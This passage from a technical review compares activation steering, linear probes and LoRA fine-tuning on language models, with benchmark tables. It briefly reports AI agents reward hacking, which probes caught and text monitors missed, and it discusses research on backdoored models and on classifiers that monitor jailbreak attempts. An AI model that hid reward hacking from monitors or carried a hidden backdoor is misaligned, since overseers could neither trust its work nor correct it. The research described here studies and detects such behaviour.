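Ordinary steering would match this if Δ were the same vector at every token, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that the instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A fixed steering vector therefore pushes too hard at some tokens and too weakly at others.

Their replacement keeps one direction z per layer but lets the strength depend on the activation:

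h' = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

The vector w and the number b determine where to steer. The method does nothing at tokens where w · h + b is negative. In GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen, the push away from looping also varied from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte, however, use gradient descent to choose w, b and z so that the steered activations match those of the prompted model as closely as possible.

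They tried this at one layer and at every layer, and compared the results with published AxBench scores for layer 20 of both Gemma models. The table includes a stronger LoRA from a later study, trained with RePS, a preference-based method.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
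| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Imitation of prompting, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Imitating the prompt at every layer beat both versions of LoRA and the prompt itself. On the smaller model, it beat prompting because it included the concept more often, but its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a simpler version, a single fixed vector applied at layer 20 with constant strength, to imitate the prompt. It scored a surprisingly high 0.903 on the larger model but only 0.311 on the smaller one. A single vector can thus do much better than the AxBench LoRA, but its performance depends heavily on the model.

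These results are good for steering, but less so for methods that avoid training. The intervention is still simple and readable, but gradient descent set its values, and it was trained to imitate a prompt that already worked. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't train a LoRA to imitate the same prompts, so LoRA may have lost because its training signal was worse. The best version of the intervention was trained to match the prompted model's internal activations, which is an unusual target. Training it on the probability of the final text instead gave lower scores (0.690 and 0.827).

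Prompts that ask for an exact format were harder to imitate with steering. On a test of such instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% when steering replaced the prompt. Using both raised the rate to 93.1%, so steering can improve on a prompt even where it can't replace one. This experiment had no LoRA baseline.

### Side effects

AxBench measures only two side effects, loss of relevance and loss of fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader evaluation, SteerScope. The researchers applied 23 methods to the same two Gemma models and measured how well the models expressed a concept, along with 11 side effects. These included changes in general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmless requests.

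Yang and colleagues' central result is that no activation steering method made either model express concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects on average. For example, all-layer imitation of prompting raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, but it worsened the 11 other measures by an average of 11% and 12% of their possible range. To check whether the result depended on giving every side effect equal weight, they drew three sets of random weightings. The result held for more than 99% of the weightings in two of the sets. In the third, where a few side effects got most of the weight, it held for 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

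LoRA was also one of the 23 methods and was trained on the same examples as the steering vectors. This table shows its effects on answers to English instructions, with all three measures on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2B, LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 2B, imitation of prompting | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
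| 2B, difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 9B, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 9B, imitation of prompting | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9B, difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Difference-in-means steering did more damage overall than LoRA in this comparison, although people sometimes recommend steering as a gentler alternative to fine-tuning. On the smaller model, it added less than a third as much of the concept as LoRA did, made the answers almost as irrelevant, and did nine times as much damage to fluency. On the larger model, it added about half as much of the concept and damaged both relevance and fluency more than LoRA did. Reducing the steering strength would reduce the damage, but it would also add less of the concept.

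Imitation of prompting compares much better with LoRA. On the larger model, it reduced relevance and fluency about as much as LoRA did, but added far more of the concept.

SteerScope used a small LoRA, which had rank 4 and changed only the attention output matrices in four layers. Its size probably didn't limit its performance, because full fine-tuning did not do clearly better, though Yang and colleagues had the resources to test that on only a few concepts. Having only 72 positive examples seems a more likely limit.

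Some side effects were helpful. Weak steering towards some concepts slightly improved the smaller model's score on a test of general knowledge, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues think this suggests that the concept and the ability overlap inside the model.

They also trained the vectors on English examples and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. LoRA kept 92% of its overall improvement on the smaller model and 94% on the larger one, while difference-in-means kept 46% and 88%. On the smaller model, difference-in-means still brought the concept into the answers about as often as in English, but the answers became much less fluent and relevant.

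Steering was also less consistent between models. The single-layer version of prompt imitation improved the overall score by 0.93 on the larger model but 0.32 on the smaller one. The plain trained vector that had failed on AxBench worked moderately well on the smaller model (0.36) and hardly at all on the larger one (0.06). LoRA improved the score by 0.80 on one model and 0.69 on the other. Anyone choosing a steering method therefore has to test it on the model they plan to use, even if it worked on another model in the same family.

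### A truthfulness test that steering won

AxBench and SteerScope both test how well a model can bring a topic into its output. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared steering with LoRA on changes in behaviour, including truthfulness, and found that steering performed better.

They studied steering inside the attention heads. A head decides how much attention one token should pay to another by comparing a query vector q from the first with a key vector k from the second. Query steering adds a vector r to every query, with strength λ, which changes the score for each token by

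λ(r · k) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. If this change were the same for every token, attention would stay as it was, because only the differences between scores matter. Steering therefore works by moving attention from some tokens to others, and some of those moves do harm. In texts of around 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often drew attention away from these important tokens. In one case, a model that Luo and colleagues had steered towards seeking power claimed that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza, when it did.

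Their method, SKOP, removes the part of r that causes this. They collect keys from ordinary tasks and find the main directions that separate the important tokens from the rest. With those directions as the columns of U, the corrected vector is

r' = (I − UUᵀ)r

The method applies the correction only to the 20% of heads where steering disturbs attention most. The vector r is a difference in means, so the method uses no gradient descent.

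The table's truthfulness score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, the same kind of score that Li and colleagues used in their experiment on attention heads. "Other abilities" is the average score on four tests of instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics, across all the behaviours that Luo and colleagues steered.

| Method | Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | Other abilities, Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness, Gemma 9B | Other abilities, Gemma 9B |
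|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.1 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Difference-in-means, residual stream | 76.8 | 20.3 | 79.3 | 21.7 |
| Difference-in-means, queries | 66.1 | 26.6 | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 | 74.8 | 50.0 |

All three steering methods made the models more truthful than LoRA did. The two ordinary methods damaged other abilities more than LoRA, but SKOP kept most of those abilities intact. SKOP also beat LoRA on the other three behaviours, which were seeking power, seeking wealth, and accepting correction by humans. On Llama, SKOP improved truthfulness more than LoRA at every training set size that Luo and colleagues tried. It also led in a multiple-choice version of the test, which doesn't need a language model to judge the answers. Llama chose the true answer 84.2% of the time with SKOP, 75.0% with LoRA and 72.0% with no change.

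A further experiment supports this explanation of the damage. It split the steering vectors in the most affected heads into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes. The part it keeps produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness but only 21% of the loss in other abilities.

There is therefore strong evidence that SKOP improves on ordinary steering, but weaker evidence that it beats LoRA, because the LoRA baseline looks poor. LoRA reduced Llama's score on grade-school maths problems from 75.2% to 29.0%, and the damage grew with the amount of training data. A developer who saw this would normally train for less time, lower the learning rate, or mix in ordinary examples. Luo and colleagues used 4,000 ordinary examples to find the directions SKOP removes, and as few as 250 helped a lot, but they gave LoRA none.

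Luo and colleagues also applied LoRA only to the query and key matrices, so it could directly change where the model attended but not what information the heads passed on. Wang and Veitch's much more successful LoRA for truthfulness changed the attention output matrices instead. Luo and colleagues describe their test as a reference point, not an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning. It shows that steering can beat a standard LoRA set-up on a small dataset, but a better-chosen LoRA might reverse the result.

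### When examples are scarce

Steering should compare best with LoRA when there are few examples, because a steering vector computed as an average needs less data than a trained set of matrices. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 researchers got a useful vector from a single pair of prompts. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues tested this idea by cutting the training data from 144 examples per concept to 24 and averaging the results over five samples. The table shows how much each method improved the overall score.

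| Method | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (no examples) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Imitation of prompting | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SAE | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The figures for 24 and 144 examples come from slightly different tests, so prompting's score changes even though it uses no examples. Those differences are small compared with the changes for LoRA.

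With 24 examples, difference-in-means beat LoRA on the larger model but did much worse on the smaller one, where it had almost no effect. It won on the larger model more because LoRA did poorly than because steering did well. LoRA lost more than 85% of its improvement there, compared with about half on the smaller model. Yang and colleagues list one LoRA configuration for each model, with a learning rate more than five times as high for the larger one, so settings chosen for 24 examples might have prevented some of the loss. LoReFT, which also learns by gradient descent, did much better than both methods with the same 24 examples.

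Scarce data therefore doesn't consistently favour untrained steering, even on a task as simple as mentioning a concept. With all 144 examples, difference-in-means achieved about a quarter of LoRA's improvement on the smaller model and half on the larger one, and SAE features achieved about a tenth on both. Trained steering has matched LoRA and, when it imitates a good prompt, outperformed it. These comparisons all use models with at most 9 billion parameters, and they test changes in what a model talks about or how it behaves. They provide little evidence about how steering would compare with LoRA at teaching a model a new skill, or when developers have thousands of examples, as they often do for fine-tuning.

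## Why does a direction that detects a concept well often fail to control it?

Linear probes were among the best methods in AxBench at detecting a concept and among the worst at steering towards it. A direction can detect a concept if activations along it vary with the concept, but it can control the output only if later layers also use it, and probes aren't trained to meet that second condition. Probes compare much better with fine-tuning when the goal is detection, where they are usually slightly less accurate but need far less computation.

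### Detection and steering scores in AxBench

Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each concept had about 72 test texts. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense; for a concept about rivers, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

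| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three methods did not differ significantly at detecting concepts, but ReFT-r1 scored more than five times as high as the probe at steering. LoRA was a baseline only for steering.

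Comparing the two SAE rows directly tests whether better detection improves control. SAE labels are often poor, so Wu and colleagues also used the training examples to find the feature whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

A classifier that only counted the words in a text, with no access to the model, scored a surprisingly high 0.914 on concept detection. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical quirks in text written by language models. A model's activations carry information about the words it has read, so a direction could also score well just by tracking vocabulary. Such a direction wouldn't necessarily be good at getting the model to write those words.

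### What a probe's loss rewards

A probe with direction w estimates the probability that an activation h comes from a text with the concept:

p = σ(w · h)

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With y = 1 for texts that have the concept and y = 0 for the rest, training minimises

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and gradient descent changes w according to

∂L/∂w = (p − y)h

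This expression depends only on the activation, the label and the probe's prediction, so it doesn't measure how adding w to h would change the model's output. Two directions that separate the texts equally well can have the same loss, even if later layers respond strongly to one and not at all to the other.

A made-up example shows how a probe can end up preferring the useless direction. Suppose a concept shifts two of the numbers in an activation. The first rises by 4 and varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1, and later layers use it to choose words. The second rises by only 1 but has a standard deviation of just 0.1, and later layers ignore it. If these variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the best probe weights each number by its shift divided by its variance:

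probe: (4 / 1², 1 / 0.1²) = (4, 100)

difference-in-means: (4, 1)

Both directions detect the concept almost perfectly. But when scaled to length 1 and added to the activation, the difference-in-means direction moves the number that matters by 0.97, while the probe direction moves it by only 0.04. Steering 24 times harder with the probe would make up the difference, but it would also push the second number far outside its normal range. In real models, most directions probably have at least some effect on the output, so a push that large is likely to garble the text.

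This could explain why difference-in-means steered better than the probe while detecting equally well, although Wu and colleagues didn't test the explanation. A single direction can also both detect and control a concept well. ReFT-r1 trains one vector for both tasks and was good at both.

### Directions that read and directions that write

An SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is on a given input, and researchers add the decoder vector to the residual stream to steer the model. AxBench used the encoder for detection and the decoder for steering, so a feature's detection accuracy doesn't directly measure the effect of its decoder vector. Arad and colleagues' output score measures that effect, and choosing features by this score improved steering.

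MLP neurons also differ in what makes them fire and what they add to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by looking at both. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Probes show the reverse pattern, often detecting a concept well but failing to control it. The trained tools they name are SAEs, probes and steering vectors, so we can conclude little about LoRA from this result.

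### Steering with lenses, SAEs and probes

If the problem is that probes are tied to the input, methods tied to the output should steer better. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested two such methods alongside SAEs, probes and difference-in-means vectors. The logit lens treats an activation x from the middle of the model as if it were the final one, and multiplies it by the matrix D that turns final activations into a score for every possible next token:

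z = xD

To intervene with the logit lens, a researcher raises the score of a chosen token, then converts the new scores z' back into an activation using an approximate inverse of D, the map from activations to scores. The tuned lens works the same way but adds a learned linear transformation. In both lenses, each feature is a token that the model could write next.

Bhalla and colleagues used ten topics easy to recognise in text, such as "yoga", "coffee" and "San Francisco". They steered four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" They counted an intervention as successful if the topic's name appeared in the next 30 tokens. To compare methods fairly, they measured the size of each edit relative to the activation it changed.

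Every probe classified its test sentences with 100% accuracy, but probes, SAEs and difference-in-means vectors all required much larger edits than the logit lens and tuned lens to make a model bring up a topic. The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, while keeping the text close to its normal coherence. Only ReFT-r1, which could be tested on just one model, was competitive with the two lenses.

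At very high steering strengths, every method made the models repeat themselves, but only the lenses made them repeat words related to the topic. When Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma too hard with the yoga probe, the model kept repeating "the one and only". The probe's direction could change the output, but its strongest effect was unrelated to yoga.

Probe and difference-in-means edits pointed in similar directions, and SAE edits were somewhat similar too. All three were nearly at right angles to the lens edits, even when every method worked. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that the first three methods tend to represent text the model has already processed, whereas lenses represent what it is about to generate. They also blame inaccurate SAE labels, and think that probes and difference-in-means vectors picked up accidental patterns in their training sentences.

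The test favours lenses because it counts words, and a lens's features are words. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens to make a model answer in French, since no short list of tokens represents the whole language. On the ten simple topics, prompting offered a better trade-off between success and coherence than any intervention, and it generally did on three more complex topics as well. The study did not include a LoRA baseline.

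### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated this question by training 90 SAEs across three models with up to 9 billion parameters, five SAE designs, and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once).

Wang and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from texts that activated it, then predict which unseen texts would also activate it. The score was the share of correct predictions, so it measured only how well people could understand what a feature responds to. They measured steering with the AxBench score on 100 features from each SAE.

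Kendall's tau compares the two rankings by taking every pair of SAEs, counting +1 if the more interpretable one also steers better and −1 if it steers worse, and averaging the results. Tau was 0.30, which means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent among the densest (−0.05).

Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the output. They amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the features that raised or lowered it most.

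| SAE steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection more than doubled the steering score on all three models, but an SAE's interpretability did not predict its gain (tau = −0.07, 95% CI −0.20 to 0.07).

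In their abstract, Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the features that steer best. The −0.07 doesn't establish this, because it is based on the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score afterwards. An SAE with a low starting score can double it more easily, and the less interpretable SAEs tended to start lower. A safer conclusion is that interpretability is a weak guide to steering, and that researchers do better by measuring a feature's effect on the output. The study also had no LoRA baseline.

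### Trying to switch off backdoors

The gap between detection and control also matters for safety. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect models with backdoors, so a natural next step is to test whether steering against the probe's direction disables the backdoor.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, and steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone who only suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

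The random directions were an important control. Steering strongly enough in any direction can disrupt a behaviour, so without this control it would have been easy to credit the probe for any backdoor that stopped working. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The results they highlight compare steering directions with one another, not with LoRA.

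### How probes compare with fine-tuned classifiers

A probe that can't control a model may still monitor it well. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared linear probes with LoRA at detecting invented names, dates and citations. They had Claude search the web to check these details in several models' answers, then trained detectors on the labelled answers.

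The linear probe read the activations at a layer near the end of the model. The LoRA version used the same kind of probe but also trained adapters in all earlier layers, so training could change the activations to make invented details easier to detect. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last two columns show the share of errors caught when the detector wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

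| Test | AUROC, linear | AUROC, LoRA | Errors caught, linear | Errors caught, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| Trivia questions | 0.948 | 0.983 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Medical answers (new topic) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| Maths problems (new task) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 68.8% | 64.8% |

LoRA had the higher AUROC on every test, but the linear probe came close. On long factual answers, the linear probe achieved about four-fifths of LoRA's improvement over the best detector based on the model's own uncertainty, which scored 0.714. Both kinds of probe held up well on medical answers, which weren't in the training data. On maths problems, the linear probe caught more errors than LoRA did, but with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA led by 69.1% to 57.4%.

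The linear probe also has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged, whereas LoRA alters the model that writes the answers. Obeso and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty during LoRA training for changes to the model's predictions. With a strong penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions barely changed, and the LoRA detector's AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.894 under their standard training. Neither detector was ready for practical use. When a model declined to answer whenever the probe flagged a likely error, cutting hallucinations substantially also meant losing about half the correct answers.

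Probes have done better at monitoring for misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared it with two separate language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned as classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of its size. They don't describe either as a LoRA.

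A probe, a smaller classifier and a classifier based on Haiku were each set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested on about 7,000 attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. With the probe as the only safeguard, about 1.4% of the attacks produced a harmful answer without being flagged. That result was better than the smaller classifier's and almost as good as the Haiku-based classifier's, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

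The probe was also far cheaper, because it uses activations that the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a probe on a model that has 46 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long. It needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, or some 21,000 times as many.

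These results are compatible with LoRA's lead in hallucination detection. Obeso and colleagues compared the two methods on the same model, whereas Anthropic's probe used activations from a larger model than either of the fine-tuned classifiers. A probe can make up for its simplicity by using what a powerful model has already computed about a conversation.

Probes and fine-tuned classifiers also make different mistakes. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned classifier. The final decision combines both scores. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power of their earlier single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Testers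 found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

A probe can also detect things that a model doesn't write down. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught some cheating by AI agents that language models had missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its main comparison is with these language-model monitors, not with a fine-tuned classifier.

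### Unfamiliar data and updated models

A probe can be highly accurate on familiar data while relying on accidental patterns that also make it poor at steering. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested several kinds of probe for detecting intent, training them on 28 datasets at a time and testing them on a 29th. The best AUROC fell from 0.998 on familiar data to an average of 0.918 on the held-out dataset. The paper attributes the drop to a correlation between intent and superficial features of each dataset, which led the probes to learn a mixture of the two.

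Fine-tuned classifiers have this problem too. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared classifiers for unsafe prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdict. One LoRA-tuned classifier was 5.8 percentage points ahead on familiar data but 13.9 points behind on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks. On another test, its false-positive rate on harmless prompts was 35 points higher. A fully fine-tuned version of the same classifier did somewhat better but also lost its lead. These comparisons didn't include a linear probe, so they can't show whether probes or LoRA generalize better to new data.

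Another weakness of probes is that they depend on the exact model whose activations they read. *SaLoRA* (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell harmful prompts and their safe responses from harmless ones, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA. The accuracy of the same probes dropped by more than 10% at every layer. A developer who updates a model may therefore have to retrain its probes, whereas a separate classifier that reads only the text doesn't depend on the model's activations.

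## How much of the gap comes from not training the intervention on the final output?

The leading explanation for why steering underperforms LoRA is that researchers compute most steering vectors without checking their effect on the model's output. Experiments that still steer with a vector, but train it by gradient descent, support this explanation. In the most direct test, on a 2-billion-parameter model, training closed 93% of the gap between difference-in-means and LoRA. But some trained vectors have steered worse than untrained ones, and researchers disagree about whether they can still learn anything about how the model works from a trained vector.

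### Two ways to choose the same vector

Suppose a researcher wants to add a vector v to the activation h at one layer. Difference-in-means sets

v = (average h on texts with the concept) − (average h on texts without it)

This needs only the activations at that layer, and Bao and colleagues call it "optimization-free". The end-to-end alternative is to look for the v that minimises

L(v) = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

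Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of a response that shows the desired behaviour, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, when v is added to h. As with LoRA, gradient descent finds the values in v, using gradients of L backpropagated through every layer after h.

For a small push, one can summarise all those later layers in a single matrix. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the approximation

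o(v) ≈ o(0) + Jv

where o is the list of scores for every possible next token, and J records how much each score changes when each entry of h changes. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, the gradient with respect to v is Jᵀg. Training therefore uses J at every step, whereas the formula for difference-in-means doesn't contain J at all. A direction that later layers respond to badly counts for as much in the average as one they put to good use.

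### An example with two numbers

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. They average (5, 2) on texts with a concept and (2, 1) on texts without it, so the difference-in-means vector is (3, 1). Only the second number affects the target behaviour, and it has to rise by 1. The first number happens to differ between the two sets of texts, but moving it garbles the model's writing. If the damage grows with the square of the movement, the loss is

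L(v) = (1 − v₂)² + v₁²

| Vector | Shortfall on the target, squared | Damage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference-in-means (3, 1) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Difference-in-means, best strength (0.3, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Trained (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At full strength, difference-in-means achieves the intended effect but does a lot of damage. Tuning the strength doesn't help much, because it scales the intended effect and the damage together. The best setting is a tenth of full strength, which is barely better than not intervening.

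Gradient descent can change v₁ and v₂ separately. The gradient is (2v₁, −2(1 − v₂)), which is (0, −2) at the starting point (0, 0), so training raises v₂ and does not change v₁. With a step size of 0.25, v₂ goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. If training started from (3, 1) instead, v₂ would stay at 1 and v₁ would shrink to 1.5, then 0.75, approaching 0.

Real data can contain many irrelevant differences like the one in the first number. In AxBench, the positive and negative examples came from different models. Wu and colleagues also took the instructions for the positive examples from whichever genre suited the concept (text, code or maths), but took those for the negative examples from all three. A difference-in-means vector may therefore partly reflect differences in genre and in the two models' writing styles.

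In practice, the damage term comes from the training responses. They are fluent and answer the instructions, so a vector that garbles the text makes them less likely and raises the loss. But the loss doesn't measure damage to abilities the responses don't use. A vector trained on answers that mention bridges could ruin the model's arithmetic without affecting the loss.

Methods other than gradient descent can also remove the harmful part. Luo and colleagues' SKOP removed the part of a difference-in-means vector that drew attention heads away from important tokens, which eliminated most of the damage.

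### Form and estimator

*Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, a note by Columbia University computer scientist John Hewitt, separates the form of an intervention from the method used to estimate it. Averaging and gradient descent are two estimators for the same form, a vector added to the activations. In a companion piece, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt writes that vectors estimated by gradient descent "just work better" at steering while maintaining the quality of the text. Testing this claim requires changing the estimator while keeping the form fixed, or the reverse.

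LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning), the best-known ReFT method, combines LoRA's estimator with a different form. It changes an activation to

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are unit-length directions at right angles to one another. Rh is the activation's current position along those directions, and Wh + b is the position LoReFT moves it to. The bracketed term is the difference between the two, which Rᵀ converts into a change to the full activation. Gradient descent sets R, W and b.

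For example, if R picks out the second of two numbers, h is (5, 2), and Wh + b is 6, then h' is (5, 6). If W equals R, the formula reduces to h + Rᵀb, where Rᵀb is an ordinary steering vector. If W is zero, LoReFT sets the values R picks out to b, regardless of what they were. LoReFT can therefore do everything a steering vector can, and can also adapt the change to the input. It usually changes only the activations of the prompt's tokens, not those of the answer.

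*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a steering vector, a rank-4 LoRA and a rank-4 LoReFT with three different losses. The first was the ordinary language-modelling loss above. The second was BiPO, an earlier method that trains the model to give a response with the concept a higher probability, relative to an ordinary response, than the unaltered model does.

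The third was their own method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), which drops the comparison with the unaltered model. It trains the model to increase

Δ = β · log p(y_c) / |y_c| − log p(y) / |y|

where y_c is the response with the concept, y is the ordinary one, and |y_c| and |y| are their lengths in tokens. The weight β is at least 1, and grows when the unaltered model finds y_c much less likely than y. A second term trains the model to prefer the ordinary response when the intervention runs in reverse.

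This table averages their results over AxBench's four settings, on its scale of 0 to 2.

| Form | BiPO | Language modelling | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.192 | 0.650 | 0.720 |
| LoRA | 0.176 | 0.640 | 0.714 |
| LoReFT | 0.076 | 0.751 | 0.770 |

Difference-in-means averaged 0.239 in the same four settings, so training the vector with the language-modelling loss nearly tripled its score and brought it level with LoRA. Under any of the three losses, the vector and LoRA score within 0.02 of each other, whereas changing the loss moves the vector's score by more than 0.5. Wang and Veitch's optimised edits to attention heads nearly matched a LoRA even at random locations, which also suggests that much of the gap comes from not training the intervention on the output.

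Some differences between models are lost in the averages. With RePS, LoRA beat the vector at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model (0.793 against 0.606), but the vector was ahead at layer 20 of the larger one (0.892 against 0.631). On Gemma 3, the vector scored 1.230 against LoRA's 0.950 with 12 billion parameters, and 1.269 against 0.982 with 27 billion. Prompting beat both methods on those two Gemma 3 models, scoring 1.486 and 1.547.

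The larger models' results may reflect only the advantage that a simple, easily tuned form has when the number of training runs is limited. It would be odd if a single vector were a better form than LoRA, which has far more parameters. Each combination of form and loss was tuned with the same number of training runs, 72 on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the Gemma 3 models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might have raised the scores of LoRA and LoReFT.

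### Trained shifts against LoRA

In November 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić came closer to isolating the estimator in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained a "shift adapter", which adds one vector per layer at every token and uses the same vectors for every input. They compared it with a rank-8 LoRA and with difference-in-means vectors added in the same places, using AxBench's 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they chose the learning rate or steering strength that did best on the other 499.

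| Method | Overall score | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Concepts scoring above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, layer 20 | 0.180 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 1.19 | 90 |
| Difference-in-means, every layer | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 132 |
| Trained shift, every layer | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 435 |
| LoRA | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 446 |

LoRA beat the better difference-in-means vector by 0.707 and the trained shift by 0.047 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.072), so training the vectors without changing their form closed 93% of the gap. The high relevance scores for difference-in-means are less impressive than they look, because most of the answers it produced lacked the concept.

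These scores aren't directly comparable with AxBench's own, because Gröger and colleagues used different instructions and judged answers half as long. LoRA scored 0.641 in AxBench and 0.914 here, but difference-in-means at layer 20 scored almost the same in both (0.178 and 0.180), so the new protocol doesn't seem to be much easier in general. LoRA more likely scored higher because Gröger and colleagues trained a bigger one, which updated every weight matrix in every layer, while AxBench's covered four layers. If so, AxBench understated how far difference-in-means falls short of a good LoRA.

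They also tried nine behaviours on 18 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Here the trained shift competed with six kinds of untrained vector, including difference-in-means, and for each run they counted only the untrained vector that did best on the test itself. Even with that advantage, the untrained vectors averaged 0.17, against 0.68 for the trained shift. The results varied a lot between behaviours:

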